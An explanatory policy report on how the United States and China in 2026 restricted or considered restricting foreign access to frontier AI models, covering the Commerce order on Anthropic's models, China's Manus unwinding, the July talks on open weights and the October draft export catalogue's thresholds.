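Harvard Law Review also considers whether the administration could have used sanctions law. The Treasury already bans some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers fall into that category. The essay judges this route even weaker than the one Commerce took.

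A court nearly had to decide some of these issues. Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable 5 into its software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion employs developers in Canada and lost access when the order took effect, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that the order restricted informational materials.

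Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on any of these arguments. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce did not concede any legal point either. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that it justified withdrawing the order by a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. On the published arguments, Commerce would probably have had a good case for controlling the weights but a poor one for controlling every foreigner's use of the API.

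### The executive order of 2 June and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had set up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to frontier models. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

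Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Axios reported that Sacks had secured that limit because he feared licensing would favour the biggest laboratories. The limit did not stop Commerce from requiring a licence under a different law on 12 June. Within two weeks, developers had a voluntary process and evidence of what the government might do if they refused a request.

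Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI opened a preview of three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners, having told officials which partners were taking part.

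OpenAI went along with this reluctantly. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners" who need them, but it called cooperation the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that OpenAI then widened the preview to users worldwide before the public launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the launch came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

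The delay to GPT-5.6 affected nearly all Americans as well as foreigners, and it was not based on a licence requirement. Engadget's headline still described OpenAI as getting "permission", which is understandable because Commerce had just used export law against a competitor that, by the government's account, had refused a similar request.

### Foreign access in December 2026

Foreign users can again subscribe to Anthropic's most capable public models. The company made Fable 5.1 generally available in early September and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under the same access rules. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's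 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

Foreign organisations' access to Mythos is less certain than their access to Fable. When Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and said it was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. The government kept some influence over who got the model even after the licence requirement ended. At the end of November Anthropic announced another expansion, for security teams in the American public sector, who can use Mythos 5.2 through a part of Amazon's cloud for US government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). It is unclear how many foreign organisations have Mythos 5.2.

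Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Commerce has used the power again, because BIS sends is-informed letters confidentially. The public learned of the June letter from a report by Axios and a statement by Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on overseas data centres, controls chips, not access to models. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and with it the only listing for model weights. To restrict a model now, BIS would have to write a new rule or send another letter, and Lutnick has expressly reserved the right to send another to Anthropic.

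## Beijing's July 2026 talks on foreign access

When Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Chinese regulators had no standard procedure for blocking a model before release or deciding who could use it, according to *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Trivium China. Since the start of the year, Chinese officials had concentrated on stopping the country's AI companies from taking their technology and staff abroad or selling themselves to Americans. In July, Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on the models as well.

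### The order to undo the Manus deal

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding by planning the steps and using other software. Engineers in Beijing built an early version, and after its release in March 2025 Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers.

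On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Its one-sentence decision gave no reasons. The deal had closed months earlier, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's client note, calls this the first completed deal China has ordered undone under its 2021 rules on security review of foreign investment. Meta replied that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026).

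Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it is not obvious why Chinese investment law applied. Chambers reconstructs the likely reasoning. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly", and the security review rules cover deals that give a foreign investor control of a business in key technologies. Manus's early development took place in Beijing, and its founder, Xiao Hong, still owned 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025. The NDRC also wrote of the Manus "project" rather than naming a company, which lets a regulator treat the work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as parts of a single project. Without published reasons this remains an educated guess, but O'Melveny interpret the word "project" similarly. Nobody can test the reasoning in court, because Chinese law makes security review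 decisions final.

Officials had also considered the export catalogue. On 8 January the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs China's export controls, said it would assess whether the Manus deal complied with several sets of rules, including those on exporting technology. Item 96 of the catalogue covers some information-processing technology, but it covers speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities. Manus, a general-purpose agent aimed at overseas customers, fits that description poorly, and according to Chambers no Chinese authority has publicly found that the catalogue applied to it.

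Even a clear breach of the catalogue would not have reversed the sale. According to O'Melveny, export controls let officials forbid a transfer of technology but give them no power over who owns a business. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, gives export controls more weight in *The Meta-Manus deal*. He thinks the deal raised serious concerns that algorithms and system designs developed in China would pass to Meta without a licence. The two accounts are compatible. The authorities may well have been worried about the technology and used investment review because it was the quickest way to reverse the sale.

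Manus announced on 11 August that it would resume operations as an independent company. Users could lose some of the data they had generated since the acquisition unless they backed it up before 23 August, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 12)* (2026). The NDRC had changed who could own Manus without restricting which foreigners could use it.

### Curbs on capital, staff and overseas deals

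Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology companies to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Moonshot AI and another model developer, StepFun, had received this guidance. Regulators had similarly decided that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission.

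The sources traced these limits to the Manus deal. US rules that took effect in 2025 already restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. The US Treasury had looked into whether the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark broke such restrictions when it led a $75 million funding round for Manus. An American fund that wants a stake in Moonshot may now have to satisfy both governments.

A month later, on 26 May, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before travelling abroad. China has long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but extending them to private firms was unusual. Some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not need permission. Bloomberg could not establish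 how many people the new limits covered or how senior they were, and its sources said the policy was not necessarily connected with Manus.

The Financial Times reported in March that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while officials investigated the company's sale. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had been advised to stay rather than formally banned from leaving. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

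The fullest set of published rules came on 1 June, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on outbound investment, in force from 1 July (Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) gives the official summary). Three of its articles matter most for AI companies, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026):

- **Article 13** forbids investors to transfer abroad any technology that China prohibits from export, or to transfer restricted technology without a licence. It also covers indirect routes, such as sending engineers overseas, giving technical guidance across borders and running training programmes abroad.
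- **Article 15** sets up a national security review of outbound investment, though its scope and procedure depend on further rules.
- **Article 28** lets the reviewers order companies to undo deals they have already completed.

The regulation's definition of "investors" includes individuals living in China, so it can cover a start-up's founder as well as the company. Mayer Brown adds that it may still cover a founder who isn't a Chinese citizen if running the business requires time in China.

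The Manus deal can't have been the original reason for the regulation, though the rules look like a response to the company, whose engineers took their knowledge to Singapore. Drafting took more than a year, so officials apparently started before Manus left China. The deal may have made the text stricter. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* points out that neither the regulation nor the official explanation mentions any particular case.

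Article 13 also restricts AI less than it first appears to, because it closes off indirect ways of exporting controlled technology but adds nothing to China's catalogue of what is controlled. If item 96 is the closest entry, an engineer who takes expertise in a general-purpose model to Singapore may not be transferring anything in the catalogue. To restrict frontier models through its export rules, MOFCOM would have to add them.

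### What Reuters reported on 7 July

The Reuters report that prompted talk of a "silicon curtain" relied on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), as The Straits Times titled it, describes a month of meetings between the authorities and leading technology companies. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission attended. The companies present included ByteDance, the start-up Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models.

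Reuters was careful to show how many of its sources supported each claim, a distinction that got lost in much of the later coverage.

| What Reuters reported | Sources |
|---|---|
| The meetings concerned potential limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three |
| Participants discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones | Two |
| The scope was still under discussion, and limits might apply only to future models | Two |
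| Officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos | Two |
| Officials talked about making leaks or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law | One |
| Officials raised the possibility of new limits on who may fund AI start-ups | One (the same person) |

It was unclear whether or when any limits would take effect, and Reuters could not find out how they might work. MOFCOM, the NDRC and the three companies did not respond to its questions.

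The discussion of both closed and open models suggests that officials had at least two kinds of restriction in mind. Restricting closed models would require developers to turn away foreign customers who use them over the internet, while restricting open-weight models would require developers to stop publishing the files. In practice, the second restriction could apply only to future releases.

The harshest proposals had the least evidence behind them. According to the risk-analysis company RANE, the law in question was the National Security Law of 2015. That law is also the basis for the security review that undid the Manus deal. A new offence of leaking or stealing proprietary technology would mostly protect closed models and training methods, since weights that a developer has published can't be leaked. The proposal to limit who may fund start-ups also relies on one person's account, but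 it is easier to believe because Bloomberg had reported a version of it in April.

Two of the sources and a third person also told Reuters that China had opened investigations in 2026 into whether Manus and other AI start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control laws. If investigators found the existing catalogue too narrow, that would help explain why MOFCOM was discussing new limits, but no outcome had been reported.

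### The Financial Times report of 21 July

Two weeks later the Financial Times described a narrower plan, citing two people involved in the discussions. MOFCOM had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of key training data abroad and downloads of model weights by foreign users. Overseas customers could still use the models and related services, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

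It is unclear whether the ministry had changed its mind. Reuters' sources may have described every option raised in the meetings, while the Financial Times' sources described the one officials preferred by late July. Either way, the plan in the second report looks much less like the American order of June, in which Commerce cut off online use of Anthropic's models. MOFCOM was considering keeping online use open and withholding the weights.

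Officials also asked for views on whether to stop foreign companies such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, and whether to oversee foreign acquisitions more closely, particularly of companies that make AI agents. Any of these measures could go into the next revision of the export catalogue, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). All were still under review.

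A ban on foreign downloads would be hard to enforce. A website can try to block visitors from abroad, but anyone in China who downloads the file can upload it elsewhere. To keep a frontier model from foreign users, the developer would probably have to give up public release and supply the weights only to Chinese customers it had checked, which would also affect Chinese developers and researchers.

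It would also shift foreign demand to Chinese data centres while Chinese companies are short of chips. An overseas business that now runs a downloaded model on its own machines would have to use the developer's API instead. The developer would gain a paying customer but would need chips to serve it.

Some foreign customers would refuse to use Chinese models through an API. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an article by Cheung and Wang (2026) in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, quotes Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, who said in 2025 that the company had to release weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". A business that can run a model itself does not have to send its data to a Chinese company or worry about losing the service. Keeping online access open would therefore preserve less of the foreign market than it seems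 to, at least among customers who distrust Chinese providers.

### The May roundtable

For a clue to how limits might work, Reuters turned to a discussion among Chinese legal experts in May. The Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court had convened it to talk about the regulation of open-source AI, and an official court journal published a summary. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three tiers, which Cheung and Wang describe as follows:

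1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with the regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier open-source technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to real export controls.
3. Developers would in principle not open-source core technology bearing on national security at all, or would open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

The proposal would give the government a procedure for stopping a release, which it lacked in July. Under the second tier, a company would have to pass an assessment before publishing the weights of a new frontier model. Under the third, it might share the weights only with selected Chinese users, or with nobody.

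Chen's tiers are weak evidence of what MOFCOM plans, because he is an academic and was speaking at an event organised by a court, which does not write export rules. The tiers also depend on how strategic or sensitive a technology is, and officials could reasonably disagree about that for almost any frontier model. Without a numerical threshold like the one in the American AI Diffusion Rule, developers could not know before training a model whether they would be allowed to publish it.

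Still, several prominent Chinese legal scholars had already made similar arguments for tiered regulation. Huang Li went further and proposed a list of models that developers would be barred from publishing, including those whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's test is narrower than Chen's and probably more workable, because evaluators can check a model for specific dangerous abilities.

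The government was also moving in this direction. On 29 June a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better rules on testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interpreted this as preparation for controlling model releases. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to the public. Cheung and Wang conclude that the idea was gaining support but had not become law.

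### Fear of Mythos and control of a national asset

Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities feared that Mythos could exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. State media had voiced the same fear, as had Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, a cybersecurity company that supplies the Chinese government. Zhou said China needed its own equivalent of Mythos.

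Restricting foreign access to Chinese models such as Qwen would not stop an American agency from using Mythos, but Trivium China argues that it could keep similar capabilities from other attackers. If a Chinese company released the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, American hackers with no access to the best American models could use it to attack China. They could also use it to attack other countries, which might blame Beijing for allowing the release. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the American think tank FDD, also describes growing concern in Beijing about the hacking abilities of Chinese models.

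Chinese models were close enough to Mythos for this to be a practical worry. RANE describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reported in June that a Moonshot model could find the flaws behind the dispute over Fable 5.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little. He argued that few people have enough computing power to use the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, the only actor that does, already has stronger models. This is a fair answer to the fear of an attack by the American government, but it is less convincing about criminals, who may need only enough chips to run one copy of a model while they look for a flaw. A well-funded gang could obtain the handful of H200s needed to run DeepSeek R1.

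The other reported motive is control of what Reuters called a critical national asset. The Financial Times' sources said MOFCOM wanted to prevent the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and star start-ups. This motive explains more of the plan than fear of hacking does. Withholding weights would serve both aims, and so would keeping foreign users on an API, where the provider can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. But the plan also covers chip designs, training data and the ownership of start-ups, which officials who mainly feared misuse would have had little reason to include.

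Open release had served Beijing well, however, and a broad restriction would have put those benefits at risk. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights partly make up for China's lack of computing power, because developers around the world improve the models for free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Publishing weights also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to popular models and helps spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries.

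They also argue that government, financial and military users in China need the weights to run models offline on classified data. This argument only supports giving the weights to Chinese institutions, which MOFCOM could allow through controlled domestic release. Foreign downloads matter for the benefits of worldwide use, which President Xi Jinping promoted that same month when he again endorsed open-source AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

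### Warnings from the companies

Companies warned the regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and hurt their ability to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's account of the Financial Times report. They had an interest in saying so, but the figures supporting them look bad for Beijing too. After visiting the Shanghai conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that foreign demand has become the main source of growth because Chinese consumers and businesses pay little for text-based AI. A growing share of Chinese developers' revenue comes from abroad.

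Nobody pays to download weights, so a ban on downloads would affect that revenue only indirectly and later. Li, the Zhipu director, described open release as a way to become famous and then earn money from API access and partnerships. Foreign customers who could not try a model on their own machines might be slower to pay for it. The broader limits that Reuters described would be far more damaging, because they could stop the companies from selling to foreigners at all.

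But the heads of Chinese laboratories said in Shanghai that the government had not pressured them to close their weights, and that Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons. Graylin and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile these statements with the press reports: the laboratories did not yet know about the plan, officials disagreed about it, or it was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

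The first explanation cannot be right for Alibaba and Z.ai, which had attended the meetings, though it might be right for others. The third fits the Financial Times report best, because the newspaper's sources described limits on foreign downloads rather than an order to keep all weights secret. Executives may also have preferred not to tell visitors from an American think tank about confidential meetings with their regulator.

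Companies may restrict their best models for commercial reasons whatever MOFCOM decides. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company in January between engineers who favoured releasing weights and managers more interested in API revenue. DeepSeek, however, intends to keep publishing its weights. If more companies follow Alibaba, foreigners will lose access to some frontier weights without any new rule, and it will be hard to tell how much government pressure contributed.

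### The release of Kimi K3

On 16 July, nine days after the Reuters report, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model ranked first on a leaderboard for web interface design, based on blind tests by developers. According to OODA Loop's summary, it also outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on most benchmarks. Anthropic had a more capable model by then, Fable 5, which had returned on 1 July, but Kimi K3 was still close enough to the frontier to be the kind of model MOFCOM had been discussing in the talks.

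Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi K3's weights in late July. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a model this capable to be released openly. The full weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 July, a day early according to Cheung and Wang. After that, Chinese limits on downloads could not keep the model from foreigners.

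The release shows that no general ban was in force by the end of July, six days after the Financial Times report. It is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do next, because Reuters' sources had said that limits might apply only to future models and had not named Moonshot among the companies attending the meetings.

The lack of a formal procedure for blocking releases probably isn't the whole explanation. In the spring, the NDRC had told Moonshot to refuse American capital without approval, apparently without needing a new published rule. Officials could presumably have asked the company to hold back the weights in the same way. They apparently didn't, or didn't insist, which suggests that they either had not settled on a policy or did not think Kimi K3 dangerous enough to justify breaking a public promise.

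American officials had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling leading American models and had threatened investigations and sanctions. On the day the weights appeared, a MOFCOM spokesperson rejected the accusation against Chinese companies and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The statement did not settle whether China would limit access to its own models.

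## China's October 2026 draft export list

On 16 October 2026, three months after the press reported the talks on foreign access, MOFCOM and China's Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the export catalogue. The proposal would mainly restrict transferring a closed frontier model, or the company that owns it, to a foreigner. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, and developers could still publish weights if they notified the ministry first. The term "Chinese AI ban", which Chinese commentators were soon using, is therefore a poor description of the proposal.

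### A draft list and a duty to register

The first part of MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) is a draft revision of the catalogue that would add 40 entries: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries want to prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment, and none of the new entries takes effect until the ministries adopt a final version.

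The second part took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register the export with MOFCOM. The exporter enters its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. Exports already under way on 16 October must also be registered.

Registration is a much lighter duty than licensing, because the announcement contains no approval step, waiting period or penalty of its own. A MOFCOM spokesperson explained the same day that exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list (CCTV News, *MOFCOM Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Revision of the Catalogue*, 2026).

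The same duty applies to all 40 technologies, including the 14 that the ministries plan to prohibit. Read literally, the announcement would let a company register and complete an export in November that would be illegal once the new list takes effect. MOFCOM would know about the plan in advance, and officials could pressure the company informally, as they did with start-ups in the spring.

The spokesperson said registration was meant to learn what technology companies want to export and to guard against risks in the meantime. The first reason is credible, because a ministry about to set numerical limits for a fast-moving industry needs to know how many deals they would cover.

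### The catalogue and the 2020 TikTok revision

The catalogue is much older than the dispute over AI. MOFCOM and the science ministry have revised it repeatedly since 2001, and the spokesperson called the new draft routine work not aimed at any country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), published by the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who say the list was updated because China now exports technology as well as importing it.

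Chinese regulations normally require two applications to export a restricted technology. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, which MOFCOM has 30 working days to grant or refuse. The exporter may not hold substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer until it receives the letter. Once the parties have signed a contract, the exporter applies for the export licence, and MOFCOM has 15 working days to decide.

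The best-known use of this procedure concerned TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the app's American business. On 28 August, while ByteDance was negotiating with buyers, the two ministries added about 23 entries to the restricted list, with immediate effect. One covered technology for "personalised information push services based on data analysis", a fair description of the algorithm that chooses which videos a TikTok user sees. ByteDance therefore needed a licence to sell the algorithm along with the app, and it did not complete a sale that year.

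The TikTok entry gave Beijing a veto over one transaction. It did not forbid anything outright or affect ByteDance's ordinary business abroad. The 2026 draft extends the same kind of veto to many more transactions, but with more precise definitions. According to the spokesperson, most of the new entries have specific technical thresholds, and MOFCOM will remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

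### Data, agents, chips and hacking tools

Some of the AI entries apply to models based on their training data, regardless of size. The ministries would prohibit exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on its "important data". Both terms come from Chinese data law. Core data concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data are a wider class of data whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the running of the economy, social stability or public health.

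A small model trained on secret grid maps could therefore be barred from export while a model hundreds of times larger, trained on public web pages, needed no licence. That makes sense if the worry is the data, because models can memorise parts of their training material, and anyone who has the weights can try to extract it. It is less clear how a developer would prove that its training set, which may run to trillions of words, contained no "important data", a category that Chinese authorities define sector by sector.

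The entries on agents are the most detailed. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the Guangzhou magazine Nanfengchuang, lists three abilities, any one of which would make an agent technology restricted:

- **Planning:** splitting a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the splitting and at least 90 per cent success on the individual steps.
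- **Teamwork:** running at least 60 agents at once, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes and with at least 85 per cent consistency.
- **Tool use:** handling at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one at least 90 per cent of the time, and succeeding at least 90 per cent of the time when a task needs three or more together.

These thresholds are not very demanding, and many commercial products probably meet them or soon will. If an agent succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, it will finish a 20-step chain without a mistake only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). An agent can therefore meet the planning threshold and still fail at most long tasks.

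The draft would prohibit exports of such an agent, rather than only restrict them, if developers built it specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. The old catalogue fitted Manus poorly, but the new one would cover such agents based on their capabilities, regardless of the language they work in.

The draft's hardware entries cover the design of AI chips and the high-speed links between chips or machines in large computing clusters. Global Times mentions designs for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional chips. Engineers place several pieces of silicon side by side on a shared base in a 2.5-dimensional design and stack them in a 3-dimensional one. Both methods get more performance from older manufacturing processes, so they matter especially to Huawei and other Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chip-making machines. According to Rong,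 these technologies appear only among the restricted entries.

The hacking entries most closely match the fears about Anthropic's Mythos that officials voiced over the summer. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and mutate it, which helps it evade security software. They would restrict, but not prohibit, exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The difference is reasonable because defenders also need to find flaws, but few need self-altering malware. The spokesperson said the prohibited technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and could also threaten other countries if criminals or terrorists obtained it.

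However, a good general-purpose model can do some of this without special training. It is unclear whether such a model would count only as large-model technology or also as technology for finding vulnerabilities or writing malware. The classification would matter a great deal to a developer that wants to publish the model's weights, because the draft is lenient toward open release but not toward malware technology. The spokesperson did not address the overlap.

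### Three tests for large models

Apart from the data rules, Rong reports three tests for the core technology of large models. A model that passes any one of them is restricted:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, that is, basic calculations, in computing it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Parameters are another name for weights. The computing threshold matches the one in the abandoned American AI Diffusion Rule.

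Developers seldom publish the number of operations in a training run, but outsiders can estimate it with a standard formula:

**training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more, for a total of six. The formula leaves out some smaller computations and later rounds of training by trial and error, in which the model generates many answers and learns from the best.

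The word "active" makes a big difference because most large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the parameters into many groups and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets a model store a great deal while doing relatively little arithmetic per token. The second test counts all of the parameters, but the number of operations depends only on the active ones.

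Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. To estimate its training compute, suppose that it resembles its 2025 predecessor, Kimi K2, which activated 32 billion of its roughly 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, or about 3.1 per cent. The same share of Kimi K3 would be 86 billion. Suppose also that Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Kimi K2. Then:

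6 × (86 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25

That is less than a sixth of the threshold. Both inputs are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for the true figure to reach the threshold. Moonshot would have needed to train a model with 86 billion active parameters on about 194 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than twelve times as many tokens as it used for Kimi K2.

Kimi K3 meets the second test, though, with 40 per cent more parameters than the limit, so it would be restricted if Moonshot had not already published it. The third test does not change the outcome.

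DeepSeek R1 would not be restricted even if DeepSeek had kept it secret. According to DeepSeek's published figures, R1's underlying model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. R1 also has only a third of the parameters needed to meet the second test, and it has long since dropped out of the top ten.

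DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls between these two. Rong puts it below the parameter limit but in the global top ten, so only its rank would subject it to export controls.

| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| 2 trillion parameters | Yes (2.8 trillion) | No (1.6 trillion) | No (0.67 trillion) |
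| Global top ten | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Restricted if unpublished | Yes | Yes | No |

For mixture-of-experts models, the parameter test will usually apply long before the computing test. In a dense model, every parameter is active, so one with 2 trillion parameters would pass 10^26 operations after training on just over 8 trillion tokens. Chinese developers have good reason to avoid dense models of that size. If an H200 chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and few Chinese companies could spare that many chips for that long.

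The parameter test is easy to check but also easy to avoid. A developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which would hardly be weaker than one with 2 trillion. If the model performed well enough, the catalogue would still cover it because of its rank.

The ranking test stays current as models improve, while any fixed number goes out of date. But a company can't know before training where a model will rank, whereas it can count the parameters in advance. Rankings also differ, and Kimi K3's first place for web design in July doesn't mean it was the best model in the world. A Chinese model could also drop out of the top ten, and perhaps out of the controls, because American companies had released several better ones that month.

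### What happens when a developer publishes weights

The ministries would exclude any technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in Three Fields* (2026) reports that AI models already published as open source are outside the controls, while future open releases can receive automatic licences.

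The exclusion cannot cover a first release, because the technology is not public until the developer has released it. If Moonshot finished a 3-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K3, the unreleased weights would be restricted technology. Publishing them would let people abroad use them, so Moonshot would have to register with MOFCOM first. Once the new catalogue is in force, it would need a licence instead, which MOFCOM says it would grant automatically, more or less as soon as the company files. After publication, the weights would be in the public domain, and anyone could pass them on without permission.

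Moonshot published Kimi K3 eleven weeks before the announcement, so the model has already gone through this process without any paperwork. So has DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose complete weights are on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence. Rong concludes that neither will face any real restriction. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so the exclusion does not apply to it.

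The exclusion probably applies only to what a company has published. Kimi K3's weights do not include Moonshot's training data or all of the methods and software used to train the model. If Moonshot sold its training methods to a laboratory in Paris, it would struggle to argue that publishing the model had made those methods public. The exclusion also would not clearly cover an improved version that Moonshot had not published.

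Automatic licensing for open release is much less restrictive than the limits on foreign downloads that MOFCOM was reportedly considering in July. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that observers had made too much of the line in President Xi Jinping's July speech that encouraged open source. Xi's next point was about security and control, and Chinese officials insist on having both openness and security even where they conflict. Webster thought that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. The draft resolves this in favour of openness, but still requires a licence before release.

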